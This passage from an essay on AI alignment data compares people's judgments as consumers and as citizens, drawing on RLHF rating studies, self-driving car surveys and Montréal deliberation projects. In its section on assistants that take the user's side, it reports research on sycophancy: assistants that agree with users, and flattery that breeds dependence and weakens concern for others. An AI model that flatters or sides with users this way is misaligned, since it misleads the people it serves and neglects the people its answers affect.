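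| Rating by written guidelines | Applies a company's rules | Neither | Vague rules that she fills in herself |
| Survey on AI for everyone | Says what AI should do in general | Citizen | Imagining only users like herself |

The exact wording matters here, as it did for the river. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adapted questions from existing datasets, including "How much do you prefer this response?" and "Would an accurate and helpful response be harmful in the real world?" A rater can answer the first from her own taste, while the second directs her attention to other people.

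The same paper tested how much scores change when researchers reword a task without intending to change its meaning. Across two pairs of wordings, the average score moved by 17.7 points, apparently on a 100-point scale, and the change was statistically significant for only one pair. About 13 per cent of participants moved by 15 points or more at least once. Two pairs are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but the result is a reason not to treat every change in score as a change of role.

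### One ranking for oneself and one for the world

The most direct comparison comes from an OpenAI project in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a series of invented requests on contentious subjects. Each person ranked the replies twice, once by personal preference and once by what "would be best for the world overall" (*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, 2026). In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe the data they released from the project.

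In the released records for one question, whether people should stop eating beef, 14 people ranked the replies once for themselves and once for the world. Eight gave the same ranking both times, four only made or broke ties, and two reversed the order of at least one pair of replies. One of these two ranked a reply defending beef as cultural heritage first for themselves and last for the world.

The gap between the roles looks small, but the question is already about what everyone should do, so many people may have answered it as citizens even in the personal ranking. People also always gave the personal ranking first and the other right after it, which made it easy to repeat the same order. One participant gave the same explanation for both. This is also only one prompt out of more than a thousand.

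The personal ranking isn't clearly a consumer's answer either, because the request came from somebody else. In 41 per cent of the 18,384 assessments, the rater was not at all likely to ask an AI system such a question. When ranking the replies, the rater can imagine being the person who asked, or can consider how the choice would affect other people.

People also wrote and rated criteria for a good reply, and these show both tendencies. A manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Raters gave a negative rating to the criterion that the AI should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law, so they didn't simply take the asker's side. Another person asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Raters gave positive ratings to a criterion that the reply should cover only those advantages, without moral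 commentary, and to another that it should point out the drawbacks for women. The first criterion serves the person asking, while the second may serve the women, though an asker could also want that information for herself.

OpenAI used rankings that people made "according to their own preference" to propose changes to the Model Spec, whose rules apply to everybody. These rankings agreed with an automatic judge's about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An adult might like an assistant that writes erotic stories for her and still not want the same default in a system that children use. OpenAI acknowledges that participants could judge erotica without having to consider children's safety.

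According to OpenAI, the study was "designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts" and didn't necessarily capture wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. Its internal reviewers weighed those effects afterwards. So the public answered largely for itself, and company staff considered the effects on society, as citizens would. That may be a reasonable way to prevent harm that no single participant could see, but it means the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how far the public, judging as citizens, would accept the rules.

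### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found a much larger gap between personal and general preferences about AI. Its six online surveys asked Americans about crashes in which a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or some pedestrians. In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of sacrificing the passenger fell to 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian.

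People answered differently about buying a car. The researchers asked 259 people to imagine riding with another person, in some cases a family member, and to rate on a 100-point scale how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Yet even those who imagined a family member in the car rated the sacrifice as more moral than not.

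In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy. Wanting other people to own such cars isn't necessarily a citizen's answer, because a selfish person would also want cars that might save her when she is a pedestrian.

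Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths but each person would rather ride in one that protects her. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody. People who see the dilemma should welcome such a law, because someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the crash would die ten times out of eleven when cars protect their passengers and once out of eleven when they minimise deaths. But support for the law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. People also said they would be much less likely to buy a car under such regulation, with a median of 21 against 59 without it.

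In the cookie experiment, by contrast, most people who bought the conventional cookie voted to ban it. Respondents may have been reluctant to legislate for cars because they were still thinking as passengers, since the scenarios put them in the car, or this could be their considered view as citizens. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that if a law made people postpone buying self-driving cars, the extra ordinary accidents might kill more people than the law saved. Which car is more moral, which car other people should have and what the law should require are all questions about everyone, but they produced different answers. Researchers who survey people about how AI ought to behave have to specify which of these questions they are asking.

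The surveys paid participants 25 cents each, concerned cars that nobody could yet buy, and described crashes whose outcomes were certain. Still, Morita and Managi found broadly similar results in Japan, according to *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023). A commentary that shares the original's title, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the questions didn't fully capture people's willingness to buy. It proposes asking people how willing they would be to buy each car and how willing they would be for others to buy it. Participants in the 100-point survey had already answered a similar question, and the gap appeared there too.

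Other researchers have tried to change the role directly. Martin and colleagues, in *How perspective-taking accessibility alters moral judgments and consumer purchasing behavior*, looked for a psychological explanation of the gap between citizen and consumer answers. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reports their suggestion that the gap may close if people explicitly consider the crash both as the car's occupant and as the pedestrian. If so, some of the original respondents answered differently as shoppers because they had not thought about the people outside the car, rather than because they rejected the citizen's answer.

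Frank and colleagues had some people judge from the passenger's perspective and others from the pedestrian's. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that those who judged as passengers were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, though most of them still preferred to sacrifice the passenger. Perspective only partly changed people's answers, as role did in the Finnish survey. But the result concerns what the car should do, and a person can think a car should sacrifice her and still refuse to buy it.

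### Assistants that take the user's side

The conflict is easier to see with self-driving cars, where somebody dies, than with chat assistants, where the harm to others is usually smaller and more spread out. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants that the researchers had instructed to hold particular opinions and personality traits. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had little or no effect.

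A reward model fitted to these preferences would favour replies that agree with whoever is asking. A citizen might dislike a system that confirms every voter's opinions. In the survey of what people want from AI, 18 per cent of respondents rejected AI that influences its users' opinions or is biased, which is weak evidence of such a dislike. But these respondents weren't the people in the experiment, and they may have been thinking of their own opinions rather than the public's. To show that people answer differently as consumers and as citizens, researchers would have to ask the same people whether their own assistant should agree with them and whether everybody's should.

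*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that flattery makes people more dependent on an assistant and less inclined to do right by others. If so, a developer who rewards return visits rewards both effects. When a user asks about a quarrel, the other person involved doesn't rate the reply.

Researchers can also write the role into the question. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked Americans to choose between an AI program and a public servant for handling welfare claims. The program was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Some participants read "You are applying for a social benefit", and others read that someone else in their city was applying. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale in 36 rounds with different speeds and error rates. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so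 they could measure how much a person's stake changes the answer.

The two wordings don't quite separate a consumer from a citizen. The applicant wants a quick and correct decision, while the other participants judge as taxpayers, who have their own interest in how the city spends its money. Someone answering as a citizen would have to consider both applicants and taxpayers, as Nyborg's political man does. Getting that kind of answer would take a third wording, such as asking which system the city should use for everybody.

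### The case for leaving ratings unframed

A developer could fairly reply that this is a lot to expect from a thumbs-up button. Ratings from users take almost no effort, whereas the people who ranked replies twice for CoVal, with written reasons and criteria, typically needed about 22 minutes per request. Ratings also come from actual use. OpenAI's team made up the CoVal requests to be contentious, and many raters would never have made such requests themselves. The mother with the school letter has a real purpose, knows her son, and will find out whether the letter works.

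Most importantly, many requests concern only the person who makes them. Nobody has a better claim than the user to judge whether a birthday poem is funny or a recipe is too hard, and a panel of citizens that overruled the user would be paternalistic. For these requests, a developer should want the consumer's answer.

How often people would judge an answer differently as consumers and as citizens depends on where the ratings come from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three collections of ratings after filtering them for conversations in which the user makes a claim. Of these, HH-RLHF is mainly about factual matters, while Community Alignment has relatively more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. For a factual question, consumers and citizens will usually both want the correct answer. They may judge a reply about a quarrel with a sister differently,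 because it can affect the sister as well as the user.

If consumers' answers imply a reward gap of +1.2 between two replies and citizens' answers imply a gap of +0.8, a reward model trained on an even mixture learns a gap of about +0.99 and still ranks the reply both groups prefer first. Mixing the roles is a serious problem only where consumers and citizens prefer different replies. A developer therefore doesn't need to ask every user both questions. It could ask them of a smaller group of raters, find the kinds of request on which the answers differ, and decide openly which answer should count for those requests.

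The defence is weaker if it treats an unframed rating as neutral. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and a private chat with a system that has just helped the user is one such setting. Users also don't see the effects of many people getting similar help. One exaggerated letter does little harm to other applicants, but a thousand make the school's priority rule useless, even though each parent may have given the reply the highest rating.

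A reward model also scores replies that nobody has rated, using what it learned from similar rated replies. If users reward an assistant for taking their side about a recipe or a poem, the model may also give high scores to replies that take their side against a neighbour, an employer or a school. So even if most ratings concern only the user, developers can't assume that the ratings won't affect other people.

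## AI projects that learn from judgments made after discussion

In a few projects, researchers have built AI systems with the help of people who talked to each other first, whereas people who rate a chat alone don't hear from anyone else the reply might affect. In the most detailed example, *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) describe a system in Montréal that scores photographs of streets for how well they serve different residents. They collected ratings before and after discussion, so their project also provides some evidence about how discussion affects judgments.

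### How twelve people's ratings became a map

The researchers contacted more than 100 community organisations and interviewed 28 of the 35 people who came forward. According to Mushkani's (2026) thesis on the same project, *The urban right to AI*, the interviewees used more than 600 adjectives to describe streets. The researchers grouped these into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity.

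Twelve of the interviewees then formed three focus groups, which each met for about three hours. Participants first scored photographs alone, from 1 to 4 on each criterion. They then explained their scores to each other, and the group agreed on a shared score for each photograph. At the end, they picked the streets they found most and least inclusive.

It is unclear how much discussion went into each shared score. Mushkani and Koseki report 120 photographs, six for each of 20 streets. If a group scored them all twice in three hours, it had 90 seconds in total for each photograph, including discussion. Mushkani's thesis mentions 20 photographs in its account of the sessions, which would allow up to nine minutes each.

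The researchers took about 250 photographs in a full circle at each of 60 places, three on each street. Participants scored two photographs of each place, and the researchers averaged the scores within six categories of participant: LGBTQ2+ people, people with impaired mobility, and older and younger women and men. To produce training data, they gave every photograph the scores from the two that participants saw of that place, which expanded the 120 rated photographs to 15,000 labelled ones.

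A program then identified features such as sidewalks, buildings and plants in each photograph, and a neural network learned to predict 28 scores from them. These were scores on four criteria for each of the six categories and for participants as a whole. The researchers set aside 15 per cent of the 60 places, or about nine, to test the network, and its predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their scores. The test measured how well the network reproduced the participants' ratings and did not check whether the participants were right about the streets. The researchers then applied the network to 45,000 photographs from Mapillary, a public collection of street images, and mapped the whole city. The map for people with impaired mobility is based on the ratings of two people.

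People almost certainly gave most of the training scores before the discussion. Each focus group mixed people from different categories, so its shared score couldn't be split into separate scores for older women and younger men, for example. Only the four overall scores could reflect what the groups agreed on. Mushkani and Koseki call these "group-level ratings", while Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, calls them "aggregate" scores, which could also mean plain averages.

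### A different judgment, but whose interests?

Mushkani's thesis treats deliberation as "part of the measurement apparatus itself" and describes the private and shared ratings as "non-equivalent evidentiary objects". People produced them by different procedures, so a city can use them to justify different claims. A private rating shows how a street strikes one resident, while a shared rating comes with reasons that other residents have heard and challenged.

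This is close to saying that discussion changes what the scores measure, and some of the evidence supports it. In several cases, participants reinterpreted a criterion, noticed other details of a street, or revised a score, so the shared scores weren't just averages of the private ones. Noticing a missing ramp teaches a participant about the street, but deciding that "accessible" should include good lighting changes what she is measuring. Even then, she may have been thinking of everybody's needs all along.

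Raters also agreed more after discussion. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between streets rather than between raters, was higher for groups' ratings than for individuals' on all four criteria. It was also higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity.

Part of that increase could occur without any discussion, because averages are steadier than single scores. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k independent raters has reliability

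kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.30 and four raters, this gives 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63. If the researchers compared three groups' shared scores with 12 people's private scores, agreement could have doubled even if each group had only averaged its members' scores. A fairer comparison would average the private scores within each group, then check whether the groups' shared scores agreed more closely than those averages did.

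The ratings don't reveal a change of role, as an invented case shows. A young man gives a street 4 for accessibility because its sidewalk is wide. Another participant, whose mother uses a wheelchair, points out the steps at the shop doors, and the young man agrees to a 2. But a 4 for accessibility already meant "Fully accessible for all users", and a 4 for inclusivity meant "welcoming to all", so the wording directed him to consider everyone's needs before the discussion began. The discussion gave him more information for answering the same question.

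Participants may have ignored that wording and scored streets by how well they suited them personally. Young men and LGBTQ2+ participants gave higher scores for inclusivity than older men, young women and people with impaired mobility. A fully informed rater who considered everybody equally would give the same score whether or not she had trouble with steps. The differences could mean that people answered as consumers, or as citizens who knew about different obstacles.

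If the participants had scored privately again after the discussion, the researchers could have checked whether these differences shrank. They would also have needed to ask how well the street worked for each participant personally, because learning about other people's obstacles can also bring scores closer together. Street Review can show only the first of the three possible signs of what discussion does, that answers lie closer together.

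*Negotiative Alignment* (2025), which uses the Montréal ratings, reports that group scores matched individual scores more closely on inclusivity and practicality than on aesthetics. This is slight evidence that discussion did not turn consumers into citizens. If it had, we might expect inclusivity to change most, since it concerns other people most directly. However, the wording of the inclusivity scale may have left less room for change.

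The network may also have altered the judgment it learned. In participants' ratings, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54), but in the network's predictions for the whole city, it correlated more with aesthetics (0.64) than with accessibility (0.51). The predictions cover different streets, which may explain some of this difference. But a photograph shows whether a street is attractive more clearly than whether people feel accepted there, so a system can lose part of a judgment even when people have discussed it carefully.

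### An image generator tuned on residents' choices

A second Montréal project, LIVS, used residents' judgments to adjust a system that generates images of public spaces. Cities can use such images to show people what a redesigned square might look like. Mushkani reports that residents suggested 634 concepts in workshops and interviews, and that the project reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. At another workshop, 24 people wrote 440 descriptions of public spaces. The researchers generated images from these and further descriptions, and kept 13,462 images.

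Eighteen people then compared pairs of images on a website. For each pair, they saw three of the criteria and chose the better image on each criterion, or "neutral". The researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune the generator with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred output of each pair, without a separate reward model.

This method needs one winner per pair, so the researchers left out neutral choices and took the majority of the three criteria. If a resident prefers image A for safety and comfort and image B for accessibility, the training data list A as the winner. The researchers settled that trade-off by counting criteria. They didn't ask her whether a safer, more comfortable square is worth having if wheelchair users can't enter it, which is the kind of question a citizen has to answer.

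Finally, 25 residents compared images from the tuned generator with images from the original one.

| Choice | Number of comparisons | Share of all comparisons | Share without neutral choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned generator better | 700 | 33.3% | 70% |
| Original generator better | 300 | 14.3% | 30% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% | – |

A developer could truthfully report that residents preferred the tuned generator in 70 per cent of the cases where they had a preference, or that they preferred it in a third of all cases. Mushkani gives a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 55 per cent for the share of neutral answers. That interval treats the 2,100 comparisons as independent, although each resident made an average of about 84. If some people choose "neutral" much more readily than others, the real uncertainty is larger.

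Participants were told that "neutral" could mean indifference, too little visual evidence or an inability to decide. Mushkani found neutral answers more common when the images looked alike, the description was vague, or the criterion depended on something the image didn't show. Some residents may also have been torn between what they would enjoy and what would be good for others, but the test can't identify them.

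LIVS doesn't show that residents answered as citizens either. Discussion helped set the criteria, but nobody compared the images once for themselves and once for the city. So the results can't show whether residents chose the tuned generator's images because they would like to sit in those squares or because they thought the squares would suit everybody.

The citizen and consumer questions can lead to different choices. Descriptions that mentioned safety sometimes produced images with police or security guards. Someone who feels protected by police might choose such an image for herself but reject it for the city after considering neighbours whom the police stop more often. Mushkani recommends that people review these images before a city uses them. *LIVS* (2025), the paper that introduced the data, acknowledges that comparisons from a single city reflect a limited range of local norms.

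### What the final judgment stands for

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, had already proposed a much larger role for judgments made after discussion, as a guide for governments, companies and the most powerful AI systems. They start from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who called the will "the last appetite, or aversion" before a person acts. They define a person's will as the full set of their final, deliberate preferences between possible futures, which determine what they voluntarily do. They define the will of humanity as the collection of everyone's wills.

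This definition gives the last answer more authority than earlier ones. If someone changes her mind while deliberating, she hadn't yet formed her will when she gave her earlier answer, so that answer didn't mismeasure it. But the definition doesn't distinguish a consumer's final preference from a citizen's. After much thought, the river family could vote for a 40-euro tax and also refuse to pay 30 euros when shopping. Konya and colleagues could include both choices in the family's will, since their definition covers people's choices in all circumstances. A council or an AI developer would still need to know which preference to use for a rule that applies to everybody.

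They also leave open how to combine people's wills, but they suggest that a system affecting only some people, such as a local government, should follow the will of those people rather than of all humanity. This is harder to apply to an AI assistant, which may help someone with a recipe and then with a petition that affects her whole street.

Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a community has a definite will independent of the procedure used to represent it. They think researchers can still produce reasonable representations of what a community wants, which respond to real changes in people's opinions. If Revel and Pénigaud are right, stabilisation is a poor account of what happens to a community's judgment, because it assumes noise, and noise is a departure from some true answer. It could still be a good account of one family's view of its own Sunday walks.

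They apply the same caution to several ways of finding common ground. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, people write statements and rate each other's, and an algorithm looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Suppose 60 cyclists and 40 shopkeepers discuss a street. All the cyclists and none of the shopkeepers support a wider cycle lane, while 30 cyclists and 25 shopkeepers support bicycle racks outside the shops. The lane has more supporters, 60 to 55, but the algorithm would favour the racks because they have support in both groups.

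Everybody could support the same statement about bike racks and still answer as a consumer. The cyclists may want somewhere to park and the shopkeepers may want customers, so their agreement doesn't make the racks a citizen's choice.

Researchers have also used language models to write a statement for a whole group and predict how each member would rate it. The Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024, writes such statements. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's aim as mediating between participants to build consensus. A system that has seen someone's opinions may predict well what she would accept, but a predicted rating is not her own judgment, because she hasn't considered the statement.

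### A chatbot before the discussion

Revel and Pénigaud proposed that AI systems could help people reflect on their opinions and then summarise the results. Li and colleagues tested the reflection part on its own. They recruited people in the United States and gave each a short, neutral description of one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

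Participants then spent seven minutes on one activity, chosen at random. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, ask what they knew and assumed, and help them consider opposing views. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. After rating the policy again, they discussed it by text in groups of three and gave a final rating. The analysis covers 1,173 people in 391 groups.

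A language model scored the quality of each discussion, including how well people justified their views and how much respect they showed for counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher, and 62 per cent of them did better than the typical group that had watched the video. Most of the improvement came from groups whose members had disagreed at the start.

The chatbot changed when people moved more than how far they moved.

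| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change before the discussion (points) | Average change from first to last rating (points) | Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 30% | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Reflecting alone in writing | 23% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Watching an unrelated video | 17% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

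During the discussion, the chatbot users moved less than people who had watched the video, 0.55 points compared with 0.70. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot users had already gained part of what group discussion offers. So if a developer collects "before discussion" ratings from people who have just used a chatbot, some of the deliberation has already happened.

The people who watched the video provide a baseline, because their ratings moved by 0.24 points on average although they had received no new information about the policy. Some of the later movement was probably also ordinary inconsistency, so a researcher who counted every change after a discussion as considered would count too many.

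Opinions narrowed in all three conditions, most among the chatbot users, but the narrowing alone doesn't show what caused it. Li and colleagues asked participants only about public policy, never about what a policy would mean for their own lives. A woman on Medicaid might give the same rating whether she opposed the work requirement because she would lose her insurance or because she thought it unfair to others. Every group also held a discussion, so the experiment compares ways of preparing for one and can't isolate the effect of discussion on whether people answer as citizens or consumers.

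Li and colleagues didn't train an AI system on these opinions. If a developer did, one AI system would have helped form the judgments that another learned from. The experiment is mildly reassuring, because people's opinions shifted in the same direction whether or not they had used the chatbot. But the researchers designed their chatbot to be neutral, and they caution that their results don't apply to ordinary commercial chatbots.

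### Learning from what users want

However a developer collects judgments, somebody has to decide what the system should learn from them. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an image generator to show his street with parking outside his shop and no cycle lane. If he is curious how it would look, only he can say whether the picture shows what he had in mind. Changing it to suit cyclists would make it a worse answer to his request, and they lose nothing if he keeps it on his phone.

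The picture becomes a problem when it is used publicly. In a council consultation, its missing cycle lane may influence a decision that affects cyclists who never rated it. A generator tuned only on ratings from people like him would learn to produce persuasive pictures of streets without cyclists.

A developer could respond by collecting the wants of everybody affected and keeping them separate, as Street Review does with its six categories. A planner could then see that young men give a street 3 and people with impaired mobility give it 1, a difference that a single agreed score of 2 would hide. She also wouldn't have to trust that a group discussion gave each side a fair hearing. But, as with the anglers and their neighbours, she would still have to decide how much each group's answer should count.

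### Learning from considered citizens

A developer could instead learn from people who have heard the evidence, listened to those affected, and said what would be right for everyone. This approach suits rules that affect everyone, such as one on whether an assistant may help someone write a misleading complaint about a neighbour.

However, these discussion groups are small and partly self-selected. Mushkani and Koseki invited 28 people to their focus groups, and the 12 who accepted had to have three hours to spare. Even if those 12 had been a random sample and 6 of them had supported a rule, the share of supporters in the city could plausibly have been anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. Group discussion would add to this uncertainty if members influenced each other. The Montréal researchers recruited people whom planners often overlook, which is a good way to discover problems but not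 to estimate how many residents have them.

Larger random samples, like those in Deliberative Polls, help with the first difficulty but can't completely remove the second, because people can still refuse to come.

The results also represent a hypothetical public. As Revel and Pénigaud point out, a Deliberative Poll estimates what people would think if they had a better chance to consider an issue. Someone who has to live with the resulting rule may never have considered the issue and may not agree. They therefore want AI-produced summaries of collective opinion to guide people's thinking, and warn against using these summaries for binding decisions. A developer could heed this warning by treating a panel's judgment as a proposal that an accountable body must defend and can revise.

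Overruling a user is paternalistic when her request concerns only her, as with the birthday poem, but not when the rule protects someone else, such as a rule against inventing accusations about a neighbour. Panels will face many cases in between, such as when a parent asks for help with a risky diet and her children eat the same meals.

The Montréal projects don't show that discussion by itself produces citizen judgments, so a developer who wants them has to ask for them.

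### Keeping both, with labels

The developer could also keep both kinds of judgment and record how she obtained each one. The label "after discussion" isn't enough, because people can discuss their own wants, or answer as citizens without any discussion. The label should also give the exact question, who answered it, what information they had, and any disagreement that remained.

| Judgment | What it suits | Main weakness |
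|---|---|---|
| A user's own want, given at once | Tone, length and taste in personal tasks | Rewards flattery and ignores other people |
| A user's own want, after reflection | Settings that a user would still endorse later | Takes effort, and the prompts may steer her |
| A citizen's judgment without discussion | Checking a proposed rule with a large sample | People may know little about those affected |
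| A citizen's judgment after discussion | Drafting rules that apply to everybody | Small groups and pressure to agree |

The main difficulty is deciding which judgment applies to a request. Suppose one request in ten seriously affects somebody else, and a program that sorts requests recognises 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the personal ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it correctly flags 90 and misses 10, but it also flags 90 that concern only the user. Half of the flagged requests would therefore be private matters answered using citizens' judgments. The wording of a request may not help, since the shopkeeper would type the same thing whether the picture was for his phone or for the council.

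A developer can avoid some of this sorting by using citizens' judgments to set limits and users' wants to choose between replies within those limits. A rule against inventing accusations would cover every letter, whether or not the user thought of it as private, and would leave most letters unchanged. The system would still have to recognise an invented accusation, but a mistake would affect one sentence rather than the whole reply. A narrower rule would intrude less on personal requests but miss more harms.

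Citizens should also decide where to draw the line between private and public matters. Mushkani proposes that cities record such decisions in a "value register", which would list each criterion as one on which the city can set a benchmark, one that remains contested, or one that photographs can't show. A standing panel of residents would update the register and could recommend that the city pause a system, while other residents could complain or appeal. A separate log would record the reasons people gave and the disagreements they couldn't settle. An AI company could keep similar records of which judgments it uses for which requests. The proposal is untested, and Mushkani leaves open whether such panels would stay representative and whether anybody would use the power to pause.

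Records of disagreement that remains after discussion are easier to act on for maps than for AI assistants. If residents still disagree, a city can publish one map for people with impaired mobility and another for everyone else. An assistant asked to write a letter must either write it or refuse, so if people still disagree about the rule for such requests, some of them will think it did the wrong thing.
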